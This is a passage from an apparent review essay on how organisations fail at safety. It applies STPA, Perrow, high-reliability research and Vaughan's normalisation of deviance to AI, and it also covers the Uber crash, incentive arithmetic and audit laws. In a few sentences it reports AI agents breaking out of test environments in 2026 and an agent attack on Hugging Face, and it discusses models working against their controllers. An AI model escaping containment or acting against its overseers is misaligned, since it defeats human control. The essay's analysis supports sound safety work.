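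The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure from the same documents and find different hazards. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which could have skewed the results further. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best method available for dangers with little or no track record, and that STPA at least records each judgement so that others can challenge it. This makes errors easier to find. But STPA lists dangers without estimating which is most likely, so it does not help a hospital that can afford only one improvement decide which to make. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the hazards they found because they lacked the data.

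STPA also has trouble with the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most, a model that works against its controllers. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) provide prompts to help analysts find the causes of loss of control, and try them on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats. They do not try to address alignment, and their framework does not yet fully cover groups of agents or systems that improve themselves. They say it is an open question whether the framework could apply to AI far more capable than today's. Mylius allowed for an untrustworthy agent, so STPA can include an adversary, but analysts still have to guess what a clever one would do. Technical experiments that stage such behaviour can improve their guesses.

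The best evidence for STPA would be that it finds dangers other methods miss. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that traditional methods found and many more. In some cases, only STPA identified the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not heard about. This is impressive if accurate, but the claim comes from the method's developers, and their handbook omits the details of the comparisons. For AI the evidence is thinner. Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. That is true, but it is weak evidence for STPA because those tests do not examine companies at all. A harder test would be whether STPA finds more dangers than a few experienced engineers would find in an afternoon's discussion. Field studies of teams that build AI are better evidence on this than examples worked out on paper.

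Carlucci and colleagues also worked from documents that describe how companies intend to oversee their agents, which may differ from what they do in practice. Someone would have to watch reviewers work to find out whether they actually read the explanation and approve the code without checking it properly.

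## The case from organisation research

Sociologists of organisations study why organisations with capable staff and written safety procedures still have disasters. They observe people at work and, after an accident, read the organisation's memos and minutes. The field's three main theories conflict over whether good management can prevent accidents in complex systems, and over how reassuring years without an accident should be.

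### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the first theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the control room instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had been trained for expected faults, but not for this combination. They could not work out what was happening inside the reactor, so they made decisions based on a mistaken picture of it, and the core partly melted.

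Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to normal accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain both terms in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving no slack for correcting a mistake. According to Perrow, a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, however competent its staff. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often.

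Perrow argued that each added safety device makes a system more complex and tempts people to take more risks. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build a system of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy Perrow considered was redundancy (adding backups). Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. A hospital could do something similar by holding every non-urgent order its AI assistant drafts until the next laboratory results arrive. But the hospital would lose some of the speed it bought the assistant for, and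 a vendor that markets the assistant as fast has little reason to suggest the delay.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators started from the opposite puzzle. Some organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, and the researchers wanted to know how. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants and electricity grids. Later researchers summarised the findings as five attributes, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes for an audience of computer scientists:

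- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff report all mistakes and near misses, and they take a long quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** People with different backgrounds offer competing explanations of an odd event, and reviewers try to find fault with the accepted one.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and keeps checking whether the known inputs explain it.
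- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise improvising when something surprises them.
- **Loose structure.** Anyone can halt operations, and people make decisions according to their expertise.

Dietterich draws three lessons for AI. The first is that an AI system and the people around it should together form a high-reliability organisation. Designers should therefore build systems that monitor for near misses and whose behaviour the staff can understand and predict.

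He also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but 2,451 alerts, or 91.3% of the total, were false alarms. Dietterich thinks a police force could cope with this if people carefully checked every alert, but that an officer using face recognition in a body camera could not do so while confronting someone who may be armed. This is his most useful lesson because it gives buyers a reason to turn down a product that does well in tests.

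His last suggestion is that AI systems should monitor staff for overconfidence and complacency, with the power to halt operations. Perrow's theory gives a reason to be wary of this, because a monitor that can stop everything is one more tightly coupled part. In a hospital, a false alarm that halted all drug orders on a busy night could hurt patients.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that high-reliability research applies to complex systems. They point out that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately kept it loosely coupled. On an aircraft carrier in peacetime, landing aircraft safely is the main purpose of the exercise, so safety rarely competes with other goals, and the crew can postpone flights in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

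AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because they do not fully understand their own models and may lose customers if they delay. The high-reliability research is therefore more useful to a hospital ward, where staff have decades of experience with the same drugs, than to a company releasing a new kind of model.

### What a clean record proves

The political scientist Scott Sagan went through formerly classified archives for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a hidden history of close calls with American nuclear weapons. These weapons had looked like excellent evidence for the high-reliability school, since none had ever caused an accidental nuclear detonation. In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan says that the school's members do not expect anyone to behave with perfect rationality. They think that a well-designed organisation can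 make up for the failings of the people in it.

Sagan thought there were severe limits to this. He gives three reasons in the abstract of *Limits of safety*, a conference paper. Backup devices in a highly complex organisation often share a hidden weakness, so they fail together. When parts are tightly coupled, one failure quickly causes others. And people look after the interests of their own part of the organisation, which limits what they learn from near-accidents.

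La Porte replied in a 1994 comment, "A Strawman Speaks Up", objecting that Sagan had turned the work of La Porte's group into a more optimistic theory than it was. He said the group had come across a few organisations that did better than existing theory predicted, and had tried to describe how. They had not claimed that other organisations could become free of accidents by copying these few.

This defence is fair, but it gives up much of the research's practical value. If the five attributes only describe certain organisations with good records, nobody knows whether an AI company that adopted them would become safer. Sagan's evidence is also ambiguous, because a close call may show that the safeguards nearly failed, as he thought, or that the last of them worked.

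### Normalisation of deviance

In Diane Vaughan's theory, a good record is a source of danger. She developed the theory by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, argued in an emergency teleconference against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

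Engineers had known for years that the O-rings were eroding, and they had recorded it openly. But each time a shuttle came back safely, people at NASA took it as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and the burden of proof gradually shifted from the engineers who had to show that a launch was safe to anyone who wanted to stop it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept breaches of safety norms because earlier breaches did no visible harm.

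On her account, the people at NASA who approved the launch were experienced, sincerely thought it was safe, and did not knowingly put the schedule ahead of seven lives. Something similar could happen on the hospital ward. A nurse approves a few drafts without opening the patient's record, because the ward is busy, and nothing goes wrong. Other nurses do the same, and a year later new staff learn it as the normal way to approve a draft.

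This theory conflicts with both of the others. In Perrow's theory, accidents surprise everyone, but the engineers at Morton Thiokol predicted what might go wrong and said so the night before the launch. The high-reliability school relies heavily on letting anyone raise an alarm, but people at NASA did so through the proper channel and lost the argument. Kroll and colleagues conclude that people need permission to dissent, but also protection and a real ability to affect the decision.

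The theories can still explain different parts of one accident. Barkett and colleagues say that the staff at Three Mile Island had become used to handling minor faults with informal workarounds, which they seldom reported. This habit explains why people at the plant had not learned more from earlier faults, while complexity explains why the operators could not understand the readings.

### Three checks and one deadline

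The dispute about backups comes down to whether safety checks fail independently. Suppose an AI company puts each new model through three checks before release: its own test team, a group of outside testers and a safety committee. Each check misses a serious fault once in 100 times. If the checks fail independently, all three miss it with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million. Kroll and colleagues, following Perrow, warn that organisations often multiply small probabilities like this and then ignore the risk.

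Now suppose that 5% of releases happen under severe deadline pressure. The testers get days when they need weeks, and the committee reads an unfinished report. Each check then misses the fault half the time. The probability that all three miss it becomes

(0.95 × 0.01³) + (0.05 × 0.5³) ≈ 0.00625

or about once in 160. The three checks now fail together more than 6,000 times as often, and nearly all of those failures occur in the few rushed releases. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

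Examining each check separately would not reveal the problem. Averaged over all releases, each check fails 3.45% of the time. An auditor who measured those rates correctly and multiplied the three together would expect all the checks to fail on the same release about once in 24,000 releases. That estimate would still be wrong by a factor of about 150.

The same arithmetic can compare remedies:

| Arrangement | All checks miss the fault |
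|---|---|
| Three checks, pressure on 5% of releases | 1 in 160 |
| A fourth check, just as exposed to pressure | 1 in 320 |
| Three checks, pressure on 1% of releases | 1 in 800 |
| Three checks, one of which the deadline does not affect | 1 in 8,000 |

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at an AI company. But the order of the last three rows depends little on the exact numbers. Adding another check helps little if the same deadline weakens it. The company would do far better to protect one existing check, for example by letting the test team take as long as it needs and report to someone who has no stake in the launch date.

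### What happened at Uber

Deadline pressure also appears in accounts of the 2018 Uber crash. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public reports on it: 18 documents from the National Transportation Safety Board, seven from Uber and 23 press articles. He labelled every relevant factor in each report, then compared the labels and merged them into a small number of general causes.

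The car detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it lost access to her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left it identified an emergency, but a rule made it wait one second in case of a false alarm. The operator heard a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact. Volvo's simple emergency braking, built into the car, would probably have prevented the death, but Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself.

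Macrae sorts the causes into five domains:

| Domain | What it covers | Example at Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the parts depend on each other | Wrong classifications stopped the software from predicting her path and avoiding her early |
| Organisational | Staffing, supervision and safety management | Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one |
| Technological | What the machine can and cannot do | The software did not assume that a pedestrian outside a crossing might be crossing |
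| Epistemic | What people know and fail to learn | Operators often met such pedestrians, but developers did little about it |
| Cultural | Shared values and assumptions | Staff had no authority to ground the cars over a safety concern |

Uber had no safety plan for its road tests and no manager dedicated to their safety. Engineers could put new software on public roads before it had passed a fixed set of track tests. According to press reports, the company wanted to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and its leaders closely watched how many miles the cars drove. Under new targets, passengers could reportedly have one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later Uber removed the software's emergency braking to reduce sudden stops. Near misses could wait days for a review. Shortly before the crash, a worried manager advised colleagues not to drive the cars "more than is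 necessary".

Regulators did little to make up for this. After California revoked its licences, Uber chose Arizona partly because the state regulated such tests lightly. Arizona did not monitor the safety of the tests, and the federal government asked only for a voluntary self-assessment, which nobody had to review.

Macrae calls his framework provisional because it comes from a single crash. Some parts also have better support than others. Federal investigators documented the cut in operators and the missing safety manager, but much of the account of Uber's culture relies on journalists' sources inside the company. Macrae also coded the evidence with Perrow's and Vaughan's theories in mind, so his results unsurprisingly resemble them.

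Despite those reservations, Macrae traces plausible links between office decisions and the car's behaviour. Uber reportedly introduced the one-second delay to make the ride more comfortable, although it looks like a programming choice. Chris Ansell, who directs the Center for Catastrophic Risk Management, recommends Macrae's approach in *The AI Two-Step*. He finds it odd that this kind of analysis is absent from discussions of AI, and wonders whether people neglect the organisation because they call the technology "autonomous".

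### Evidence about AI companies

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI companies are repeating old mistakes. Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons":

- **Organisations perceive risk poorly.** An American healthcare model used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been looking for bias and still missed this.
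- **Incentives discourage safety work.** Boeing suppressed safety activities on the 737 MAX for business reasons. At AI companies, Kroll and colleagues say, staff earn rewards for releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch.
- **Rushing becomes permanent.** The US Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back into service, leaving out safety work, and later lost it. Kroll and colleagues see the same haste in talk of an "AI race".
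- **Nobody wants bad news.** Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that higher interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. At Meta, a senior executive named her conference room "Only Good News".
- **Safe components do not make a safe system.** The operators at Chernobyl insisted that they had followed the procedures. AI companies similarly leave safety to filters.
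- **Designers pass responsibility down.** Prosecutors charged Uber's test driver with negligent homicide. If a medical chatbot recommends drugs that should not be combined, people will blame the nurse who failed to notice.

The historical examples are much stronger than most of the AI ones. The healthcare model is a documented case, and a former Meta employee testified that the company ignored its own research on Instagram and teenagers' mental health. On incentives and haste, however, Kroll and colleagues mainly describe what they take to be common practice. Their best general evidence comes from field studies they cite, in which people working on responsible AI said their companies' structures and incentives hindered their work. None of this evidence shows how a developer of the most advanced models decides that a model is ready.

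Barkett and colleagues look at those developers directly, using four mechanisms from the research on Vaughan's theory. One is production pressure, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. They cite competition between a few companies, and between the United States and China, and claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies as it did at NASA. Their sources for that claim include a theoretical model of an AI race and a book from 2014, neither of which could contain observations of today's release decisions.

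False assurance means treating past success as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, people trust both the model and the tests more, and stricter tests become harder to justify. This temptation is plausible, though Barkett and colleagues do not document a company giving in to it. They mention the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

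Vaughan used "structural secrecy" to mean that the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products came first. These complaints are real evidence, but they fit production pressure better than structural secrecy. A researcher who resigns because managers preferred the product usually thinks the managers heard the warning and ignored it.

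The 737 MAX is a useful comparison for the last mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight. The subsystem Boeing had added, MCAS, was software that pushed the nose down to compensate for the effect of larger engines. At first it was a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more power while letting it depend on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. When the sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and the pilots of two aircraft could not stop it. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

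AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether the results permit a release. This is the best supported of the four because anyone can check it in published documents. But "erosion" is a slightly odd word for it, because independent oversight of AI was never strong.

Barkett and colleagues write that the conditions they describe are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI safety are far more aware of these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage. They do not think awareness is enough if the structure stays the same, but they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

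### Disasters chosen afterwards

Case studies of disasters, like accident investigations, have no comparison group. Finding that nine in ten organisations that had disasters were under deadline pressure would mean little if the same were true of organisations without disasters. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review that found drift in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare, but the 33 studies it reviewed had applied Vaughan's idea from the start.

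Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people know after an accident which warning mattered, while managers beforehand see many warnings at once. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing flights despite a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. No shuttle would have flown if managers had treated every waiver as a reason to stop.

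Defenders can rightly reply that a company does not need to know how often drift causes disaster before it takes an easy precaution, such as answering every safety objection in writing. But a company deciding whether to delay a major release for three months would need to know roughly how much the delay would reduce the danger, and case studies cannot provide that estimate.

A comparison with safe organisations would help, and the high-reliability school did study such organisations, but technologies as different as an aircraft carrier and a space shuttle cannot be compared directly. Barkett and colleagues suggest a more practical test, which uses the successive versions of safety policies that AI companies publish. The revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, or follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if they are drifting. Researchers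 could do this without anyone's permission, which matters because companies control access.

### A component that plans

Reactors and aircraft may also be poor guides to AI because their parts do not plan. A valve cannot find a way round a safety rule, whereas AI agents broke out of their test environments in 2026. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but that it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

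The component also keeps changing, because developers train and update it while it is in use. Macrae notes that safety procedures meant for a small experiment may have to cover thousands of miles on public roads. He recommends that a company expand its operations only as fast as it can learn from them.

Kroll and colleagues reply that people exaggerate how new AI is. Older machines could surprise their makers too. On one shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then interpreted the same sensors differently. Large internet platforms change constantly and still run reliably, thanks to staff whose job is to manage that risk. This is a good answer about change and surprise, but it doesn't deal with planning, because a cracked diode doesn't pursue a goal. They also decline to discuss risks from hypothetical future systems, where the worry about planning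 is greatest.

Organisations have always depended on employees, who, like AI agents, can plan, hide mistakes and find ways round rules. The operators at Three Mile Island worked around faults, and managers at Boeing and NASA overrode objections. Decades of research on supervising people whose work nobody can fully check could therefore apply to AI agents better than research on mechanical parts such as valves does.

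The comparison with employees also has limits. Employees can lose their jobs or go to prison, and they differ from one another, so one of them may notice what the rest have missed, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If a company replaced its three human checks with three copies of a model, their shared training could make the checks fail together, as the deadline did in the calculation. Dietterich's advice to combine diverse models would help only if those models fail in different ways.

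### Culture cannot be installed

Even if the diagnosis is right and AI companies are drifting, it is unclear what they should do. Investigators often recommend a better safety culture, but the sociologist Susan Silbey, whose work Kroll and colleagues discuss, warns that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install. In her view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history and reflects who has power in it. Telling staff to speak up, for example, will not change much if the last person who did so lost a promotion.

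Experiments on dissent support the same conclusion. Assigning someone to play devil's advocate has only a small effect if the others can tell that the dissent is just a procedure. Critics can still be valuable if they are independent and have access to information. Kroll and colleagues cite a study in which a sociologist was particularly useful as a critic, helping to challenge the argument that a system was safe.

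The best reply to Silbey is that managers can change rules and authority even if they cannot order a new culture. Kroll and colleagues describe how large internet companies limit failures of their services. Managers decide in advance how much downtime a service may have. If it exceeds that limit, developers have to hold back new features until the service is stable. Managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. Delaying a launch therefore no longer depends on an engineer being brave enough to object the night before.

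A similar rule could work for AI safety. A company could decide in advance which test results would stop a release, and make that decision hard to override. But the rule about downtime lasts because failures drive away the company's customers. When an AI system's failures mostly harm people who aren't customers, managers have much less reason to keep such a rule once it becomes expensive.

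## The case from incentives, institutions and power

Whether managers keep an expensive safety rule depends partly on who pays when something goes wrong. Courts, insurers, regulators and competitors influence that decision from outside the company. Some political scientists and economists therefore argue that research on AI accidents has to include them.

### The last step before the harm

After an accident, people usually ask who meant harm or which system misbehaved. An early paper, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), points out that either answer describes only the last step in a long chain of causes. It also leads to remedies for that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for the culprit, when an earlier step might be easier to change.

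Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. If a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, studying engineers' mistakes makes sense. But often the risk would have stayed much the same, because anyone in that job would have faced the same pressure. Their structural perspective on risk focuses on such pressures. They compare this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

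AI could make war more likely even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused one. For example, better data processing might let one country track another's nuclear submarines. The second country would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, for fear of losing them. Some historians argue that railways similarly made war more likely in 1914, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Others dispute how much this mattered.

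For accidents, the influence of existing competition and institutions on AI matters more. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the Uber crash as an example. They attribute the disabled emergency braking to engineers' fear that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Better engineers would have faced the same pressures.

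Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't fully apply their own test to this case, because they don't compare Uber with another company under similar pressure. Waymo, which was developing self-driving cars at the same time, was one such company. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes it as reportedly having a strong safety culture and deploying its cars cautiously. Competition probably made Uber's accident more likely, but it did not force every company to behave like Uber.

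### A month's delay

An invented example shows how a company can know the risk, want no accident and still release a dangerous model. Suppose another month of testing would cost the company $100 million in lost business and cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by two percentage points, say from 5% to 3%. The expected saving is

0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million

The delay saves society twice what it costs. But suppose the company would bear only a fifth of the damage, and the rest would fall on people who could not recover their losses. The company would then expect to save $40 million by delaying, less than the $100 million the delay costs, so it releases the model.

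More generally, a company that considers only money will delay if

s × Δp × L > C

where s is its share of the loss, Δp the reduction in the chance of an accident, L the total loss and C the cost of the delay. With these figures it delays only if it bears more than half the loss. Liability, insurance and audits can all change its decision, but each can also fail to.

| Arrangement | What the company expects to save by delaying | Decision |
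|---|---|---|
| It bears a fifth of the loss | $40 million | Releases |
| Courts make it bear 60% | $120 million | Delays |
| Courts make it bear 60%, but it has only $4 billion | $80 million | Releases |
| It is liable for everything and fully insured at a fixed premium | Nothing | Releases |
| It is liable for everything, and its insurer charges less for the lower risk | $200 million | Delays |
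| It bears a fifth, and would lose $80 million in contracts if an audit showed it had skipped the tests | $120 million | Delays |
| It bears a fifth, and would pay a $3 million fine for skipping the tests | $43 million | Releases |

Liability fails when an accident causes more damage than the company can pay for. A company that owes $6 billion in damages and has $4 billion goes bankrupt, and the victims lose the other $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would cover the shortfall, but a fixed premium removes the company's reason to be careful. To charge companies less when they test more, the insurer has to know how much testing they did, which requires something like an audit.

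Competition raises the cost of delay. Much of the $100 million is business that would go to rivals, so delay costs the company more than it costs society. If every company had to wait the extra month, customers would have nowhere else to go, and the cost to each company might fall to $30 million. The company would then delay even if it still bore only a fifth of the loss. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasize norms and institutions that bind everyone at once. They admit that these are hard to build, because national regulators often lack money and expertise, and no authority stands above countries.

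The two percentage points in the example are invented. Economists could not produce a real estimate on their own, because it would have to come largely from engineers who had tested the model. A company that underestimates the risk may release the model too early even when it is liable for all the harm.

### Whose losses count

Someone also has to decide which harms to include in the $10 billion. If the errors of a hospital's AI assistant mostly hurt patients who never find out, or who can't afford a lawyer, no court or insurer will count that harm.

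In a 2023 *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that no group of experts, least of all one made up only of technologists, should decide alone which risks count, which harms matter and which values AI should serve. This goes further than the economic argument, because a government could make companies pay for every recorded loss and still leave out the people whose losses nobody had recorded.

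In *AI's social sciences deficit* (2019), Mona Sloane and Emanuel Moss argued that AI engineers need a broad range of social sciences, including those that use qualitative methods. Irving and Askell's experiments measure how accurately people answer a question that the researcher has chosen. An interviewer or fieldworker can discover that it was the wrong question, for example because patients worry less about wrong doses than about waiting all night for any dose.

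Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers provides the most recent evidence on whose harms researchers study. Safety papers made up 6.4% of all papers at the conferences in 2025, up from 0.5% five years earlier. Direct harm to society came up in 11% of the safety papers and 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it the central subject.

These numbers partly follow from the researchers' definitions, which put discrimination under ethics and allow each paper only one label. A study of a racially biased medical model would therefore count as ethics almost automatically. The researchers also found that only three of 254 papers about race, drawn from all the fields, described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, a result that depends less on these definitions.

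The division affects company safety policies as well as vocabulary. Silva and Oduro note that most safety policies published by leading AI companies have no threshold for discriminatory harm, so no amount of it would trigger a safeguard. They mention two exceptions. NVIDIA's policy sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

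The critical position would change the design of a trial of the hospital's AI assistant. The researchers would ask patients and nurses which outcomes to record before choosing any measures. They would also look for patients whom the assistant might serve badly, such as people whose records are almost empty because they have rarely seen a doctor.

Suppose these patients make up 5% of the total, and the assistant makes a serious error in 6% of their orders but in only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is

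(0.05 × 6%) + (0.95 × 0.5%) = 0.775%

which would satisfy a hospital that had set its limit at 1%. A trial with one order for each of 1,000 patients would produce about three errors among the 50 with poor records and five among the other 950. Three errors are easy to dismiss as bad luck. The researchers would therefore need to recruit many more of these patients and set a separate limit for them. They might also do fieldwork to find out why the records are so thin and whether anyone notices when these patients get the wrong drug. Finally, patients' representatives would help decide whether the results were good enough, a decision that usually belongs to the hospital and the vendor.

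All this makes the trial larger and slower, which is easiest to justify when one group plausibly faces a much higher risk than average.

### An old problem with old remedies

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that competition can make companies neglect safety, but they are less alarmed by it. They think that accidents are mainly the responsibility of the companies that develop and deploy AI, that markets will often give those companies enough reason to be careful, and that regulation should cover the cases where markets don't.

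Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers, who all competed at the expense of safety. Other people bore much of the cost of accidents, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. Once regulators made companies bear that cost, they stopped competing this way. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the same tools for AI, sector by sector: standards, inspections and audits, liability, and labels showing buyers how safe a product is. They also want governments to gather evidence early and make society more resilient. They oppose drastic measures designed for a superintelligent machine, which they think would do harm if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

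Narayanan and Kapoor's main modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and is now the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence, and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains which companies succeeded. They may be right, but four companies is a small sample, and they say the consequences of Tesla's approach are still unclear. Waymo also belongs to Google's parent company, which can afford to wait longer for a return.

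In social media, by contrast, competition from TikTok pushed other platforms to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to show that a feed caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The hospital assistant could resemble either. Its errors may be harder to trace than a car crash, which leaves a wreck and a recording, because the effects of a wrong dose in a very ill patient may look like the illness.

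Their optimism also depends on companies adopting AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. To show why complex models are hard to validate, they cite a sepsis prediction tool made by the medical software company Epic. Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it did well in internal tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. This is not very reassuring, because the tool was already in use before anyone found the fault. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

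Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that the risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are hard to reconcile with that assumption, because they had not yet reached customers.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a general race between countries to neglect safety, because a country that deploys AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their view differs less from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's than it appears to, because they leave military AI out of their analysis, and most of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's international examples are military.

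### Auditing the company

Several institutions have begun to ask for evidence about how AI companies are run. The most detailed proposal is by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent experts to check the safety and security claims of companies that build the most capable models, and to examine the whole company. They argue that testing one model in isolation can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the company, and that a model can do harm even if it is only used internally.

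Auditors would therefore see governance records and interview staff as well as test models. They would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture at intervals, and monitor the software continuously. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance:

- The lowest level matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of such models.
- At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. The leading companies should aim for this soon.
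- The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At the very top, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

So a company could meet the near-term goal and still deceive its auditors about something important. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to clarify insurance cover for AI and to require audits when they buy AI systems. These measures would work through the same incentives as the premiums and contracts in the delay example. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI, and might gain business from these measures, but the paper also proposes a body to audit the auditors.

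Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The requirement applies to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. The company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted report.

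CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. That reply addresses capacity but not the lack of standards. Without them, two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a safety officer has enough power to stop a release.

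The penalties are also small. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A $3 million fine would not change the outcome in the delay example. The published report could matter more if customers, insurers or investors act on it.

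As of December 2026, no company has had to undergo one of these audits, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. Congress may also intervene. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties on developers. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors outlined a revision in November that would let stronger state laws stand. She had not released the full text by the end of that month.

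The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a common testing method.

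The companies met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the later date. The accord may produce useful information about companies, but a company would not break the law by missing a date.

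### Too general for an engineer?

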